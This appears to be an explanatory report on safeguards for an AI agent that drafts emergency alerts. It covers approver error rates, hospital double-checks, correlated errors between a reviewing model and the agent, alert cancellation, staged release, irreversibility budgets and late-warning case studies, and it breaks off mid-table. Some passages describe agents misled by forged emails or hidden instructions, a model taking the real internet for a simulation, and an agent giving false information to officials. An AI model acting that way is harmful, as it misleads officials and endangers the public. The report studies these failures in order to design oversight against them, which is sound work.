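If two approvers each miss 10 percent of bad alerts and their mistakes are independent, both will miss 0.10 × 0.10, or 1 percent, of bad alerts. Suppose instead that 30 percent of each approver's misses have a shared cause, such as a faulty gauge that both rely on. The shared cause makes both approvers miss 3 percent of bad alerts. Each misses another 7 percent for separate reasons, and those misses coincide on about 0.07 × 0.07, or 0.5 percent, of bad alerts. Both approvers therefore miss about 3.5 percent in total, which is much lower than the 10 percent for a single approver but more than three times the rate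 for independent approvers.

Requiring a second approver also blocks more good alerts. If each approver independently approves 98 percent of good alerts, requiring both approvals blocks about 4 percent of them (1 − 0.98 × 0.98). The table compares several rules.

| Rule for sending an alert | Bad alerts sent | Good alerts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One approver | 10% | 2% |
| Two must agree; no shared causes | 1% | 4% |
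| Two must agree; 30% of misses shared | 3.5% | 4% |
| Three must agree; 30% of misses shared | 3.0% | 5.9% |
| Two approvers, with a third to settle disagreements; 30% of misses shared | 4.4% | 0.1% |

A third approver with the same blind spot adds very little protection. Giving the second approver a different source of information would help more. If that halved the share of misses the two approvers have in common to 15 percent, they would pass 2.2 percent of bad alerts.

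Using a third person only to settle disagreements looks much better, because it gives up only a little protection against bad alerts and blocks almost no good ones. The table somewhat understates how many good alerts this rule blocks, because approvers can also share reasons for rejecting a good alert. If 30 percent of wrongful rejections had a shared cause, the rule would block about 0.7 percent of good alerts, still far fewer than the 3.4 percent blocked when two approvers must agree.

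Blocked alerts matter more when most proposals are good. If an agent proposed 1,000 alerts, 20 of them bad, a single approver would let two bad alerts through and block about 20 good ones. If two approvers had to agree, and the same 30 percent of misses were shared, they would let through fewer than one bad alert on average but block about 39 good ones. The county would prevent one or two more false alerts but block 19 more genuine warnings. That could be a terrible trade if the warnings were lost, or a reasonable one if the approvers resolved their disagreement within a minute.

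Real approvers may do considerably worse than these examples. With the best of the four screens that Hossain and colleagues tested, people approved 24 percent of an agent's unsafe requests and rejected 14 percent of its legitimate ones. If two such people shared 30 percent of their misses, together they would pass about 10 percent of unsafe requests. If their wrongful rejections were independent, they would block about 26 percent of legitimate requests.

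Adding approvers is less effective against inattention. In Anthropic's test of Claude Code's permission prompts, about 86 percent of testers approved a clearly dangerous command. Even if two such testers decided independently, both would approve it about three-quarters of the time.

### Double-checking in hospitals

Hospitals have far more experience with second approvers than emergency agencies do. Many require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them, because a wrong dose, like a public alert, can be hard to undo.

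Double-checking by nurses has a disappointing record, largely because the second nurse rarely checks independently. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, cites observations by Westbrook and colleagues in which nurses followed the double-checking rule more than 90 percent of the time, but only about 1 percent of the checks were fully independent. Most were "primed", meaning that the first nurse's information or behavior influenced the second. For example, the first nurse might hold out the syringe and say "that's five milligrams, right?" Primed checks did not significantly reduce medication errors.

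An audit of signatures would have missed this problem, because a county's software could record two approvals for every alert, in full compliance with the rule, even if the second approval added little protection.

*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, helps explain how this happens. The hospital required two registered nurses to sign for medicines, and staff met the requirement with primed checks when they were short of people and time. The researchers described the process as "performative at best". Some nurses also saw little point in repeatedly checking a familiar medicine for a familiar patient. One asked why the process was necessary when the dose had been right on Wednesday and had not changed.

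A second check exists for the rare occasion when something has changed. It is still reasonable to ask whether a routine dose of medication needs one, and an official might ask the same about the fifth evacuation alert from an agent that got the first four right.

People skip much of a double-check even in a simulation. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff practiced giving an opioid in a room with planted errors and hazards. They found or avoided a median of six of the eight problems but completed a median of only one of the seven double-check steps. The most common step was checking the dose, which 48 percent did, and fewer than 30 percent completed any one of the others. Doctors did no better at the double-check than nurses or healthcare assistants, so a more senior second approver would not necessarily be more thorough.

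*Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* found that double-checking was associated with a 30 percent lower risk of missed doses. Of the 260 prescriptions that staff had double-checked, 11 had omitted doses. But the units or patients that received double-checks may have differed in other ways. The same study cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking. Most of the comparisons in that review did not define or measure whether the checks were independent.

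These studies mostly tested a weak form of double-checking, so they do not show that a second person is useless. Good evidence about the strong form is scarce because hospitals rarely practice it. Alerting software could enforce some of the independence that busy wards fail to achieve, for instance by hiding the first approver's decision, but it could not make the second approver think carefully.

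### Sagan's case against automatic redundancy

The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that additional safeguards can make a system less safe. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) describes three ways in which adding guards might not make nuclear facilities more secure.

One risk of adding a safeguard is a common-mode error, in which one fault defeats every safeguard or the new safeguard brings a new fault with it. Each additional guard, for example, is another person who might help a thief. Similarly, each additional approver of public alerts needs an account, and if that account can also originate alerts, an intruder has one more password to steal. NORAD's false warnings of 1980 also came from a safeguard, the messages that NORAD sent to check that its lines were working.

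The second is shirking. People may take less care when they know someone else is also responsible. The first approver may assume the second will catch any mistake, while the second assumes the first has already looked. With the numbers above and 30 percent of misses shared, two approvers would do no better than one careful approver if working as a pair raised each person's miss rate from 10 to 24 percent.

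The third, which Sagan called overcompensation, occurs when an organization takes larger risks because it feels protected. A county might raise its agent's population limit from 15,000 to 100,000 because two officials now approve every alert. The chance of a false alert might fall, but the worst one would reach many more people.

Redundancy can still help under Sagan's argument. In 1979, separate radars and satellites showed within minutes that NORAD's attack warning was false. They worked well partly because a radar performs the same whether or not a satellite is also watching. People become less careful when they know someone else is checking, so the benefit of adding an approver is harder to predict than that of adding a sensor.

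### Whether a second AI counts

A second AI model would be cheap, available at any hour and able to check an alert in seconds. It would also be unaffected by some causes of human error, such as tiredness at the end of a shift. The main doubt is whether it would detect mistakes the first model missed.

Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

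*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes became more alike as their capabilities improved. Models grading other models' answers tended to favor models similar to themselves. A second model that reviews an agent's alerts might therefore be too lenient when both models have misread the evidence.

The 60 percent figure cannot directly replace the 30 percent in the earlier calculation. It measures how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong, but a county needs to know how often the second model is wrong when the first one is. The studies also used general test questions and models that are now old, and they include no comparable figure for models reviewing evacuation alerts.

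More accurate models could still make a better pair, even if more of their errors overlap. Two models that each passed 2 percent of bad alerts, and shared 60 percent of those misses, would together pass about 1.2 percent, compared with 3.5 percent for the two illustrative human approvers. A county should therefore measure how many bad alerts the pair lets through, and not choose a weaker second model just because it differs from the first.

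The information given to the second model may matter as much as the choice of model. In Anthropic's tests, fresh copies of Mythos 5 recognized most of the evidence as real, while the original session had recognized almost none of it. The copies had the same training, so starting fresh must have made most of the difference. Anthropic's monitor also caught far more when it could not read the agent's explanations.

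A fresh copy of the model would still share some causes of error with the first. If someone sent a forged email about a dam failure, both copies might accept it as real or follow an instruction hidden in it. An official could also believe the email, but could phone the dam's operator to check.

### Three ways to combine people and models

#### An agent and one official

In the simplest arrangement, an agent prepares the alert and an official approves it. The agent can compare every coordinate with the flood map, while the official may know that a drill is under way or that a bridge has recently closed. But the official normally sees the finished alert before judging the situation independently, which primes them to agree with it and makes automation bias more likely.

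Having an official draft the alert and a model compare it with the source, instead of the reverse, could be better at catching some errors, such as Washington's misreading of the tsunami bulletin. The model should read the source before the draft, because otherwise the official's conclusion could influence the model too.

#### Two officials

Two human approvers can question each other, phone the scene and answer publicly for their decision. But they may have heard the same radio message, taken the same course and sat in the same room all night, so they could make the same mistake. A junior officer might also hesitate to overrule a supervisor.

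The wording of the rule affects what the second official checks. The FCC's recommendation after Hawaii, which NPSTC quotes, calls for a second credentialed person to "validate the message content". An official could take that to mean checking the spelling and the target area, which were both correct in Hawaii's message. The rule should also tell the second official to verify that the threat is real.

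Staffing is the main obstacle. Smaller jurisdictions may already be unable to pay for the software and personnel that IPAWS requires, according to the Congressional Research Service, and a second officer on every night shift would add to that cost. FEMA allows authorities to share permissions so that they can send alerts on each other's behalf, and neighboring counties could use a similar agreement to approve each other's alerts instead of hiring more staff. The neighbor's duty officer would know less about local roads but would be in a different building and would have had no part in the original decision.

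#### Two models and one official

Having a second model review each alert before the official does would take seconds and need no extra staff. But the official might check alerts less closely once two models have agreed on them. Suppose the second model stopped half of the bad alerts, but its approval made the official pass 20 percent of the rest instead of 10 percent. Then 10 percent of bad alerts would still reach the public, the same as without the second model.

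The county could reduce this risk by letting the second model object but not approve. If it found nothing wrong, the official would see no sign that it had checked the alert. If it found a problem, the official's screen would show the evidence, such as a line in the captain's transcript that named a different levee. The official could then correct the alert or override the objection. Because the second model could not block an alert by itself, its mistakes would take up some of the official's time but would not stop a genuine warning.

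For a local flood, this arrangement is probably better than requiring a second official who may be asleep. Two people should still approve an alert to a whole state, with the models as additional help. A mistake would affect many more people, and two models are too likely to make the same errors for the second to replace a person who can seek out new information.

### Making the second check independent

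According to the hospital review, the second nurse in an independent check should compare the prepared dose with the original order before looking at the first nurse's check. An alerting authority could apply the same principle by giving the second approver separate data and a separate channel, and by hiding the first approver's decision.

Data sources are separate if the same problem would not make both wrong. A second river gauge is useful if it has its own power supply and communications link. A traffic camera that shows water in the street may be better, because a fault in the gauges could not affect it. Two summaries of the same gauge reading count as one source.

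A separate channel lets the approver confirm a report without relying on whoever sent it. For the emailed report of a dam failure, the approver should phone the operator on a number the county already has, because a forger could put a false number in the email. For the same reason, the agent should not place the call or report what the operator said.

Hiding the first verdict from the second approver keeps it from influencing their decision. When the fire captain calls about the east levee, the software could send the recording and the gauge data to the agent and the second approver at the same time. The approver would mark the area in danger and decide whether it needed a warning before seeing the agent's alert. The software would then show both areas on one map and highlight any difference.

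Working in parallel would also save much of the time that an independent check normally takes, because the approver would listen to the captain while the agent drafted the alert. If their areas matched, the alert could go out almost immediately. The approver would still need to read the agent's wording, which the comparison of areas would not cover.

This procedure cannot remove every shared cause of error. If the captain said "east" and meant "west", both the agent and the approver would mark the wrong bank unless one of them checked another source. The county should keep a list of such dependencies, including the radio channel, the flood map and the training that all its officers receive, and decide which justify a backup.

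The county could also measure how independent its approvers' mistakes are. In the practice system, it could show two approvers the same 100 faulty alerts separately. If each missed 10 and their mistakes were independent, they would miss about one alert in common on average. Missing three or four in common would suggest a shared cause, though with numbers this small it could also be chance. The county could look for a cause in the alerts both missed, and it could run the same test on an AI model before letting the model review real alerts.

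## Cancelling and correcting an alert that has already gone out

Even two careful approvers will occasionally let a bad alert through. A rollback, which fixes many software errors by restoring a system to an earlier state, cannot undo an alert, because an alert's main effects are on people. By the time an official notices the mistake, some people have woken their children or started driving. A false alarm can also reduce people's trust in the authorities, as The Conversation pointed out after a false nuclear alert in Ontario in 2020.

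An alerting authority that sends an alert by mistake can still cancel it and tell people about the error. Hawaii cancelled its false missile alert within five minutes but took 38 minutes to send a correction.

### What Cancel and Update messages do

The CAP standard from OASIS includes a scenario in which officials cancel a false alarm. Automatic telephone dialers stop calling, highway signs reset, and broadcasters deliver the cancellation message to their audiences.

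IPAWS works differently, according to an explanation by one of its systems architects, Ham (2019), in *CAP Cancel question*. A cancellation or update goes through these steps:

1. The origination software writes a new CAP file with the message type "Cancel" or "Update". The file identifies the earlier alert by its sender, identifier and time of sending.
2. IPAWS rejects a cancellation if the earlier alert has already expired. In Ham's words, "You cannot kill a dead man."
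3. Phone networks take a cancelled alert out of service immediately. For an update, they remove the old alert and send the new text to phones.
4. Radio and television equipment drops a cancelled alert from any further broadcasts. This has almost no effect, because stations rarely repeat alerts, and it produces no new announcement.
5. IPAWS posts the cancellation on its public internet feed without defining what it means, so apps and websites have to interpret it themselves.

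The public hears nothing about a cancellation. Cancelling an alert does some good on a phone network that repeats alerts, because people who enter the area later will not receive the false one, but it changes almost nothing on a network that sends each alert only once. According to the mailing-list post *How should the IPAWS Alert - Update - Cancel message lifecycle work?*, phones must also keep alerts for 24 hours, so people may still be able to open a false alert long after officials have cancelled it.

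An agent that had learned the CAP standard might expect a cancellation to inform the public, and could tell the duty officer that the public had been informed. Even the standard's maintainers find cancellation confusing. According to an OASIS discussion, there are several ways to cancel a CAP message, "each with subtle meanings".

FEMA's *Updating and Canceling Alerts* (2020) warns that a correction sent as an update may not reach people who have left the area or turned alerts off since the first alert. Broadcasters will probably not pass updates on, and some origination software cannot send updates or cancellations. FEMA advises authorities to correct a false alert over the same systems that carried it, including EAS and WEA, and to notify the media and police.

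### The echo alerts in Los Angeles

Los Angeles County cancelled its misdirected Kenneth Fire alert in January 2025 and sent a follow-up telling people outside the intended area that it did not apply to them. In the following days, some phones kept receiving emergency messages, even though the county's software and outside tracking services showed no active messages in IPAWS. Some of these "echo" alerts came from other alerting authorities, so the county's software could not have been the only cause.

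Los Angeles County relayed an early explanation from federal officials that cell sites had lost power with messages stored in their control software, and had probably sent them when the power returned, although the messages were no longer active. If so, the cancellation had not removed the stored copies.

The FCC (2026) later identified switching between networks as another possible cause of some of the duplicates. Phones detect a repeated alert by its identification number, but each carrier assigns its own numbers, and one carrier uses different numbers on each generation of its network. After switching networks, a phone can therefore display an old alert again as if it were new.

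Both explanations could be right. A cell site might have sent an old message to a phone that had already displayed it under another number. A person or agent checking IPAWS would have seen no active alerts and might have told worried callers that nobody was sending any.

Networks could also resend old corrections. If a phone received "disregard the evacuation alert" a day late, just after a genuine evacuation order, its owner might ignore the order. Every correction should therefore state the time of the alert it corrects. The county has since added the date and time to its alert templates, which helps people recognize an old message even if it arrives late.

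### The FCC's proposals

In June 2026 the FCC proposed that all carriers use the same identifier for each alert, so that phones could detect duplicates on any network. This would have blocked some of the repeated alerts in Los Angeles, but only on phones that had already displayed the message. A phone that had been off or out of range would still have shown an old evacuation warning as if it were new.

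IPAWS already gives each message a unique identifier, but the identifier is too long to transmit efficiently. The FCC suggests shortening it with a hash, and asks which methods would rarely give two messages the same result. A match between a false alert and its correction would be especially harmful, because phones would treat the correction as a duplicate and hide it.

The FCC also proposed that carriers repeat each alert once a minute until it expires. Currently, one major carrier does this, some send an alert only once, and others repeat it a limited number of times after a delay of several minutes. For alerts that last 24 hours, carriers would stop five minutes early, because some phones lose their record of an alert slightly too soon and display it again. Verizon supported one-minute repeats but preferred to limit them to the first 15 minutes.

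Regular repeats would help people who drive into a flood zone after the first transmission, or whose phones briefly lost service. But a false alert would also reach more people until someone cancelled it. If the FCC adopts the rule, alerting authorities will have more reason to practice cancelling quickly.

### Releasing an alert in stages

The simplest substitute for a rollback is to hold the alert briefly before release, as some email programs do. A hold helps only if something during it could reveal the mistake. In Hawaii, the first sign of the mistake was the tone on the officer's own phone, so a silent 60-second countdown might have passed unnoticed. During the hold, origination software could sound the alert tone in the watch center and display the outgoing message on a large screen.

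A staged release goes further by sending the real alert to a small area first and to everyone else 60 seconds later. The first area would include the emergency operations center, so that staff would receive the alert on their own phones. Because CAP adds shapes together, the first area could also include the streets in greatest danger, so that the people with the least time would not have to wait. EAS can seldom target anything smaller than a county, so staging would work only for phones, and the software would need to hold the radio and television alert until the second stage.

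#### How many people a mistake would reach

Suppose an agent mistakenly addresses an alert to all 10 million people in Los Angeles County, and the alert goes out in stages. The first stage covers 5,000 people, but the same cell sites also reach 20,000 others nearby, and some of their phones will display the alert too. In FCC tests in 2022, more than two-thirds of the phones that should have been able to suppress an alert meant for another area failed to do so. If two-thirds of the 20,000 receive the alert, the first stage reaches about 18,300 people.

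| Release method | Chance that staff stop the alert in time | People reached on average |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | None | 10,000,000 |
| 60-second first stage | 50% | About 5,010,000 |
| 60-second first stage | 90% | About 1,020,000 |
| 60-second first stage | 100% | About 18,300 |

Almost all the benefit depends on how quickly staff react. Hawaii's agency cancelled its alert about four minutes after the officer's phone sounded, and Los Angeles County took nearly three minutes to cancel its own. A 60-second stage would have ended before either agency acted. Staff might react faster if they only had to press a pause button, because they would need a reason for doubt rather than proof of a mistake. The countdown should also start when the phones in the operations center sound, since delivery can take up much of the minute.

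Releasing the alert in stages would not have contained the Kenneth Fire error, because the same fault in the first stage would have sent the alert to the whole county immediately. Everbridge's software shows how many polygons an originator sent and how many the system used, so users can tell whether an alert went countywide. A staged release should check this automatically before the second stage, but the check would come too late if the first stage had already gone to the whole county.

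#### What the minute costs in a real emergency

In a real emergency, everyone outside the first stage would receive the warning a minute later. Someone walking at three miles an hour covers about 260 feet in that time, which could be enough to reach higher ground. In a missile attack that left 12 to 15 minutes to warn the public, the delay would use 7 or 8 percent of the time. It would usually make an earthquake warning useless, but would matter very little for a tsunami that is hours away.

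The county also has to decide what happens if nobody responds during the first stage. For a flood, the software should continue automatically, because staff may be too busy to press a button. For a statewide missile alert, requiring someone to confirm the second stage would be safer, provided the watch center always has enough staff to do so.

### Expiry times, prepared corrections and a stop control

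An expiry time ends an alert even if no person or agent does anything. Google's *Event changes or expiration*, a guide for organizations that publish alerts, recommends expiry as the best way to end an alert, followed by an update marked "All Clear" and then a cancellation. The imaginary county's two-hour limit would stop a forgotten false alert from repeating all night. It could also end a genuine warning too early if the agent had crashed and nobody renewed the warning, so the software should remind the duty officer shortly before an alert expires. Expiry does not help people who have already acted on a mistaken alert.

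People who have received a false alert need a correction, and Ontario's experience shows that preparing the text is not enough to get one out quickly. At 7:23 a.m. on January 12, 2020, the province's emergency operations center alerted all of Ontario to an incident at the Pickering nuclear plant that had not occurred. The correction went out at 9:11 a.m., according to Alert Ready's *Statement in Response to Radiological Hazard Alert in Ontario* (2020). The Government of Ontario put the delay at 108 minutes.

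The duty officer had recognized the mistake immediately. The center had a template for ending a mistaken alert, but nobody could find it, CP24 reported. Supervisors did not know how to send a proper recall and gave no immediate orders, and the alerting system's provider advised against a second alert. Officials also disagreed about whether the correction had to be sent as widely as the original, according to the National Observer (2020). A rumor of a fire at the plant the night before added to the confusion.

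Software could settle most of these questions in advance by creating a correction with every alert and keeping it on the same screen. The correction should go to everyone the alert reached, not just people in the area officials approved. In the case of the Kenneth Fire alert, a correction sent only to the approved zones would have missed almost everyone who needed it.

The wording depends on the mistake. If there is no flood, the correction could read, "DISREGARD 2:12 AM evacuation alert. We sent it by mistake. There is no flood." But if the agent warned the wrong side of the river, that message could be deadly. The county would instead need something like "West bank: disregard 2:12 AM evacuation alert. East bank: LEAVE NOW." The software can prepare both versions, but a person has to choose which one to send.

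Finally, officials need a stop control that works even if the agent has crashed, is giving false information or is still trying to send alerts. Shutting down the agent would not be enough, because the phone networks could go on repeating its last alert. Some existing software has a similar weakness. Everbridge (2025) tells users to cancel or update an IPAWS message before they stop its incident. If they accidentally stop the incident first, they have to contact technical support.

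A good stop control would first block alerts waiting to go out, then cancel the active ones that officials select, and then withdraw the agent's permission to send more. It should not revoke the county's digital certificate, because the county needs it to sign the cancellation and the correction. Officials should also be able to cancel from a separate computer, in case the fault is in the alerting software.

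Disconnecting the source of bad data is sometimes better than stopping the whole system. After ShakeAlert issued a false earthquake warning in December 2025, its operators temporarily disconnected some Nevada stations to prevent another, according to an article republished by the Office of Congressman Kevin Mullin. The rest of the network could keep issuing warnings, though detection in Nevada was probably slower with fewer stations. A county could similarly disconnect a faulty river gauge and let its agent keep using the others.

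### Irreversibility budgets

These substitutes deal with one alert at a time. Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes a limit on the combined effect of everything an agent does. The proposal is for military AI agents, and it works as follows:

1. Each tool call has an irreversibility score from 0 to 1. Reading a database scores 0, and transmitting an authorization to release a weapon scores 1.
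2. Software adds up the scores of all the calls the agent has made.
3. When the total reaches a budget that the commander has set, the agent must pause until a person authorizes it to continue.

The agent must also show the operator its planned calls and how much of the budget they would use. Agents working as a group share a second budget. In Sahoo's example, eight surveillance drones have budgets of 5.0 each but a shared budget of 25.0, so they cannot all spend their full individual budgets.

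Suppose an alerting agent has a budget of 5.0, and a countywide alert scores 1. The agent could send a false alert to 10 million people and still have four-fifths of its budget left. It would not have to pause until it had sent five such alerts.

Reducing the budget to 0.5 would not solve this, because the total includes only calls that the agent has already made. The total would be 0 before the false alert and 1 afterwards, so the agent would pause only after sending it. The software would need to add the proposed alert's score to the total before sending the alert. Any budget below 1 would then block every countywide alert until a person approved it, but a simple approval rule would do the same.

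The scale also makes different harms look equal. Because no action can score more than 1, a false missile alert to an entire state uses the same amount of the budget as five minor actions that score 0.2 each. Counting the people an agent has alerted would be more informative, and the flood agent's limit of 25,000 residents in 24 hours already does this.

Budgets are more useful against a series of actions that each look harmless. An agent might send an evacuation alert, close a road and redirect buses, with each step making the response harder to reverse. A shared budget could also catch several agents that each alert a different neighborhood because of the same false report.

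A budget can cause a missed alert. Sahoo warns that an adversary could manipulate safety measures to force agents to do less. For example, someone could send a county hoax reports until its agent had used up its budget, just before a real flood. Sahoo illustrates the system with an invented mission rather than an experiment and says its measures still need calibration, so a county has little basis yet for choosing its scores. Corrections should not count toward the budget, whatever scores the county chooses. Otherwise, a run of false alerts could prevent the agent from helping to correct them.

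### Whether an agent should send corrections by itself

The delays in Hawaii and Ontario are a strong argument for letting an agent send corrections. An agent that detects a mismatch between the approved alert and the one IPAWS received could send the affected people a correction within seconds, while officials might still be discussing who has authority to act.

But a correction can be a false all-clear, which is more dangerous than a false alert. ICSF (2010), an organization that supports fishing communities, quotes a witness who said that after Chile's earthquake in February 2010, an operator from the navy's oceanographic service stated three times on the radio that a tsunami was impossible. The earthquake and tsunami affected 123 fishing settlements and destroyed about 2,700 vessels.

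People may be quick to believe that a danger has passed even without an official message. A tsunami from Chile reached Hilo, Hawaii, just after midnight on May 23, 1960, hours after an official warning. Many people who had evacuated returned because the first waves were only a few feet high, according to USGS (2010). Larger waves followed. The tsunami killed 61 people in Hawaii, National Geographic reported. An all-clear from the government would presumably have brought back more people.

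An agent could issue a false all-clear for the same reasons it might issue a false alert. It could believe a forged email saying the levee was intact. It could also conclude that a real flood was an exercise, as Claude Mythos 5 concluded that the real internet was a simulation, and retract the county's warning in good faith.

The agent's authority should therefore depend on what the correction would tell people. The flood county could use these rules:

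| Action | Who may take it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pause an alert before its second stage | The agent, once per alert and for at most two minutes, while it calls the duty officer | A wrong pause causes a short delay |
| Tell people outside the approved area that the alert is not for them | The agent, if separate software confirms that the alert went too far | The warning stays in force for the people officials meant to reach |
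| Cancel an alert | An official | Later arrivals could miss a genuine warning |
| Say that there was never any danger | One official, after checking a source outside the agent | A mistake could send people back into danger |
| Say that a real danger has passed | An official, after hearing from experts at the scene | Conditions can improve briefly and then worsen |

The second rule would have suited the Kenneth Fire alert, because software could have established that the alert went beyond the approved area without having to assess the danger from the fire. The rule would be unsafe if officials had approved the wrong area. The agent's message should therefore tell people only that the county did not intend the alert for them, and that they should still leave if they see danger.

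Corrections also need separate limits in the enforcement point. The limits of one new alert an hour and 15,000 residents should not apply, because a correction may have to follow within seconds and reach everyone who received the mistake. Instead, the enforcement point should require each correction to refer to an alert the county has sent, use an approved template and go only to the area that alert reached. A compromised agent could then do less harm with this permission, because it could not use a "correction" to send a new warning or contradict another authority's alert.

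Requiring a second official for every correction would probably do more harm than good. One official can check the river gauge or phone the dam. In Hawaii's 2018 false missile alert, doubt about whether a missile was coming accounted for very little of the delay in issuing a correction.

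## When waiting for approval costs more than a false alert

Waiting for approval can delay a warning too long, just as it delayed the correction in Ontario. In three recent disasters, people received an official warning late or not at all. Reviews of these disasters help separate the delays caused by approval from those with other causes, which removing an approval step would not fix.

### Three late or missing warnings

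#### Maui, August 2023

The fire that destroyed much of Lahaina, on Maui, was the deadliest US wildfire in more than a century. KION reported that the island's warning sirens did not sound and that the county's emergency management chief, Herman Andaya, resigned amid the criticism that followed. Only two of the five sirens along the burned coastline were working, according to Hawaiʻi Public Radio (2024).

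Andaya was at a conference on Oahu that day. As the fire spread, he asked an assistant whether the west side of Maui had lost any buildings, and she did not know, according to Civil Beat (2024). He later defended leaving the sirens off, saying people might have mistaken them for a tsunami warning and gone inland, toward the fire. A quicker approval process would not have changed that judgment.

According to the Office of the Governor of Hawaiʻi, the state's review found that a lack of planning, unified command and coordination led to poor communication, which hampered the evacuation. The Fire Safety Research Institute (2024), which carried out the review, also found that the county's emergency agency had never finished reviewing a 2018 fire in Lahaina.

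#### West Altadena, January 2025

The Eaton Fire started at about 6:15 p.m. on January 7 in the mountains above Altadena, in Los Angeles County. The county ordered several areas east of Lake Avenue to evacuate at 7:26 p.m., but did not order the areas west of it to do so until 3:25 the next morning. All but one of the fire's 19 deaths occurred west of Lake Avenue, according to LAist.

Citygate Associates' *Investigation Report of the Eaton Fire Evacuation Alerts* (2026) traces the last part of the delay. At 2:18 a.m. a chief at the command post heard on the radio that the fire was spreading west and immediately recognized that more people had to leave. The chief and a representative of the county's emergency management office chose the zones to evacuate, and the representative relayed them to the emergency operations center at about 3:00. Staff there sent the evacuation orders 25 minutes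 later.

That makes 67 minutes between recognizing the need for the orders and sending them. Nobody seems to have opposed the orders, so the time went on choosing zones, passing the request along and preparing the alert. The request took 42 minutes to arrive, a delay that faster alerting software would have done little to shorten. According to FireRescue1, only one person was sending alerts for three fires that night.

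The longer delay before 2:18 is disputed. Citygate Associates found "no failure" by the commanders, who could not see the fire's movements because high winds had grounded all aircraft. It also noted that the main fire front did not cross Lake Avenue until around 5:13 a.m. But the county fire department requested this review, and the position of the front is a poor measure of the danger from windblown embers. A house west of the avenue was on fire at 12:55 a.m., and at 2:33 a police officer reported that a whole street there was burning.

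Fire Safety Research Institute's *New Report Shows Fire Shifted Toward West Altadena Hours Before Official Accounts* (2025) describes a state-commissioned report that also found that the fire moved toward west Altadena earlier than official accounts indicated. Fire department staff in the field recalled suggesting, shortly before midnight, that the county evacuate the foothills as far west as La Cañada. According to Los Angeles County, the commanders did not recall this. McChrystal Group's *After-Action Review of Alert Notification Systems and Evacuation Policies* (2026) notes in an amendment that text messages from that time named only two zones, both already under evacuation orders. The messages are therefore weak evidence that anyone rejected a request to evacuate west Altadena.

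Unclear authority may have contributed. LAist's *LA County report on Eaton and Palisades fires finds failings* reported that the McChrystal Group found confusion over who could make evacuation decisions. The state attorney general has since opened an investigation, according to Los Angeles County's *Eaton & Palisades Fires After-Action Reviews and Reports*.

#### Kerr County, July 2025

At 1:14 a.m. on July 4, the National Weather Service sent a flash flood warning for Kerr County, Texas, to phones, radio and television. The warning came 106 minutes before the Guadalupe River reached flood stage at Hunt, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the National Weather Service's Actions to Support Kerr County* (2026). Kerrville, farther downstream, had only 26 minutes. The flood killed at least 117 people in the county.

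The county's own alert came much later. At 4:22 a.m. a volunteer fire chief asked for a message through CodeRED, which alerts people who have signed up. NewsNation's *‘Replace the people that failed us.’* quotes a recording of the dispatcher's answer: "We have to get that approved with our supervisor." A sergeant approved the request one minute later, according to The Texas Tribune (2025). The message did not go out until 5:01, according to the sheriff's testimony reported in Texas Public Radio's *Kerr County officials confirm 40-min lag in response on July 4* (2025).

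Approval therefore took about one of the 39 minutes. The sheriff said the two dispatchers were overwhelmed with calls. The river at Hunt reached its highest recorded level at 5:10.

Before 4:22, the problem was that the people in charge were asleep. The county judge, who heads emergency management, was at a house outside Austin, and the emergency management coordinator was at home sick. Weather Service staff began calling the coordinator and the sheriff's office at about 3:38, but did not reach the sheriff's office until 4:32 or the coordinator until 6:19. The Weather Service staff could warn the public but could not order an evacuation, because Texas law reserves that power for local officials, according to the Texas Senate and House General Investigating Committees' *Report on the Camp Mystic Flood Disaster of July 4, 2025* (2026).

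In both Altadena and Kerr County, approvers decided quickly once the request reached them. A county that measures only how long an approver spends on a confirmation screen will therefore miss most of the delay. It should also measure how long a request takes to reach an approver at four in the morning, and how long the alert takes to go out after approval.

### Why earthquake warnings are automatic

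An earthquake sends out a fast, weak wave, followed by a slower one that does most of the damage. The first travels through the earth's crust at roughly 6 kilometers a second and the second at about 3.5. At 50 kilometers from the source, the damaging wave arrives after about 14 seconds. The warning has to go out after the first wave reaches enough seismometers and before the second reaches people.

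In the Nevada earthquake of December 2024, ShakeAlert's first message gave nearby cities only two to eight seconds' notice. Even the simplest confirmation screen Hossain and colleagues tested took people 16 seconds, so waiting for approval would have made the warning useless there.

False alerts from the system are also rare and do fairly little harm. Someone who takes cover under a desk for an earthquake that never comes loses a minute, though a sudden alert could frighten drivers or interrupt surgery.

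### A rule for sending an alert

Let *p* be the chance that the threat is real, *L* the loss that a timely alert would prevent, and *F* the cost of a false alert. If the county sends the alert, its expected loss from a false alert is (1 − *p*)*F*. If it stays silent, its expected loss from a missed alert is *pL*. It should send when the second is larger:

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*F*, which is the same as *p* > *F*/(*F* + *L*).

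If a timely alert prevents 100 times as much harm as a false one causes, the county should send an alert whenever the probability that the threat is real is above about 1 percent. If the ratio is 20 to 1, the threshold is just under 5 percent.

Under this rule, FEMA's "at least as likely as not" standard makes sense only if a false alert does as much harm as a missed one. The standard seems too strict for a flood that could kill people in their sleep, although a county can issue a milder advisory while it gathers evidence.

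#### When an approval step is worth its cost

An approval step does two things. It catches a share *c* of false alerts, and it loses a share *d* of the benefit of real ones, by delaying some and wrongly blocking others. It is worthwhile if it saves more than it loses:

(1 − *p*)*cF* > *pdL*.

Dividing both sides by *pL* gives the largest share of the benefit that the step can lose and still be worthwhile, (1 − *p*)*cF*/(*pL*). The table shows this share for three invented cases, along with the equivalent delay, assuming that the benefit falls to zero at a steady rate over an hour for the floods and over 12 minutes for the missile.

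| Case | *p* | *L* | *c* | Largest tolerable *d* | Equivalent delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood, strong evidence | 0.95 | 100*F* | 0.9 | About 0.05% | 1.7 seconds |
| Flood, uncertain evidence | 0.50 | 20*F* | 0.9 | 4.5% | 2.7 minutes |
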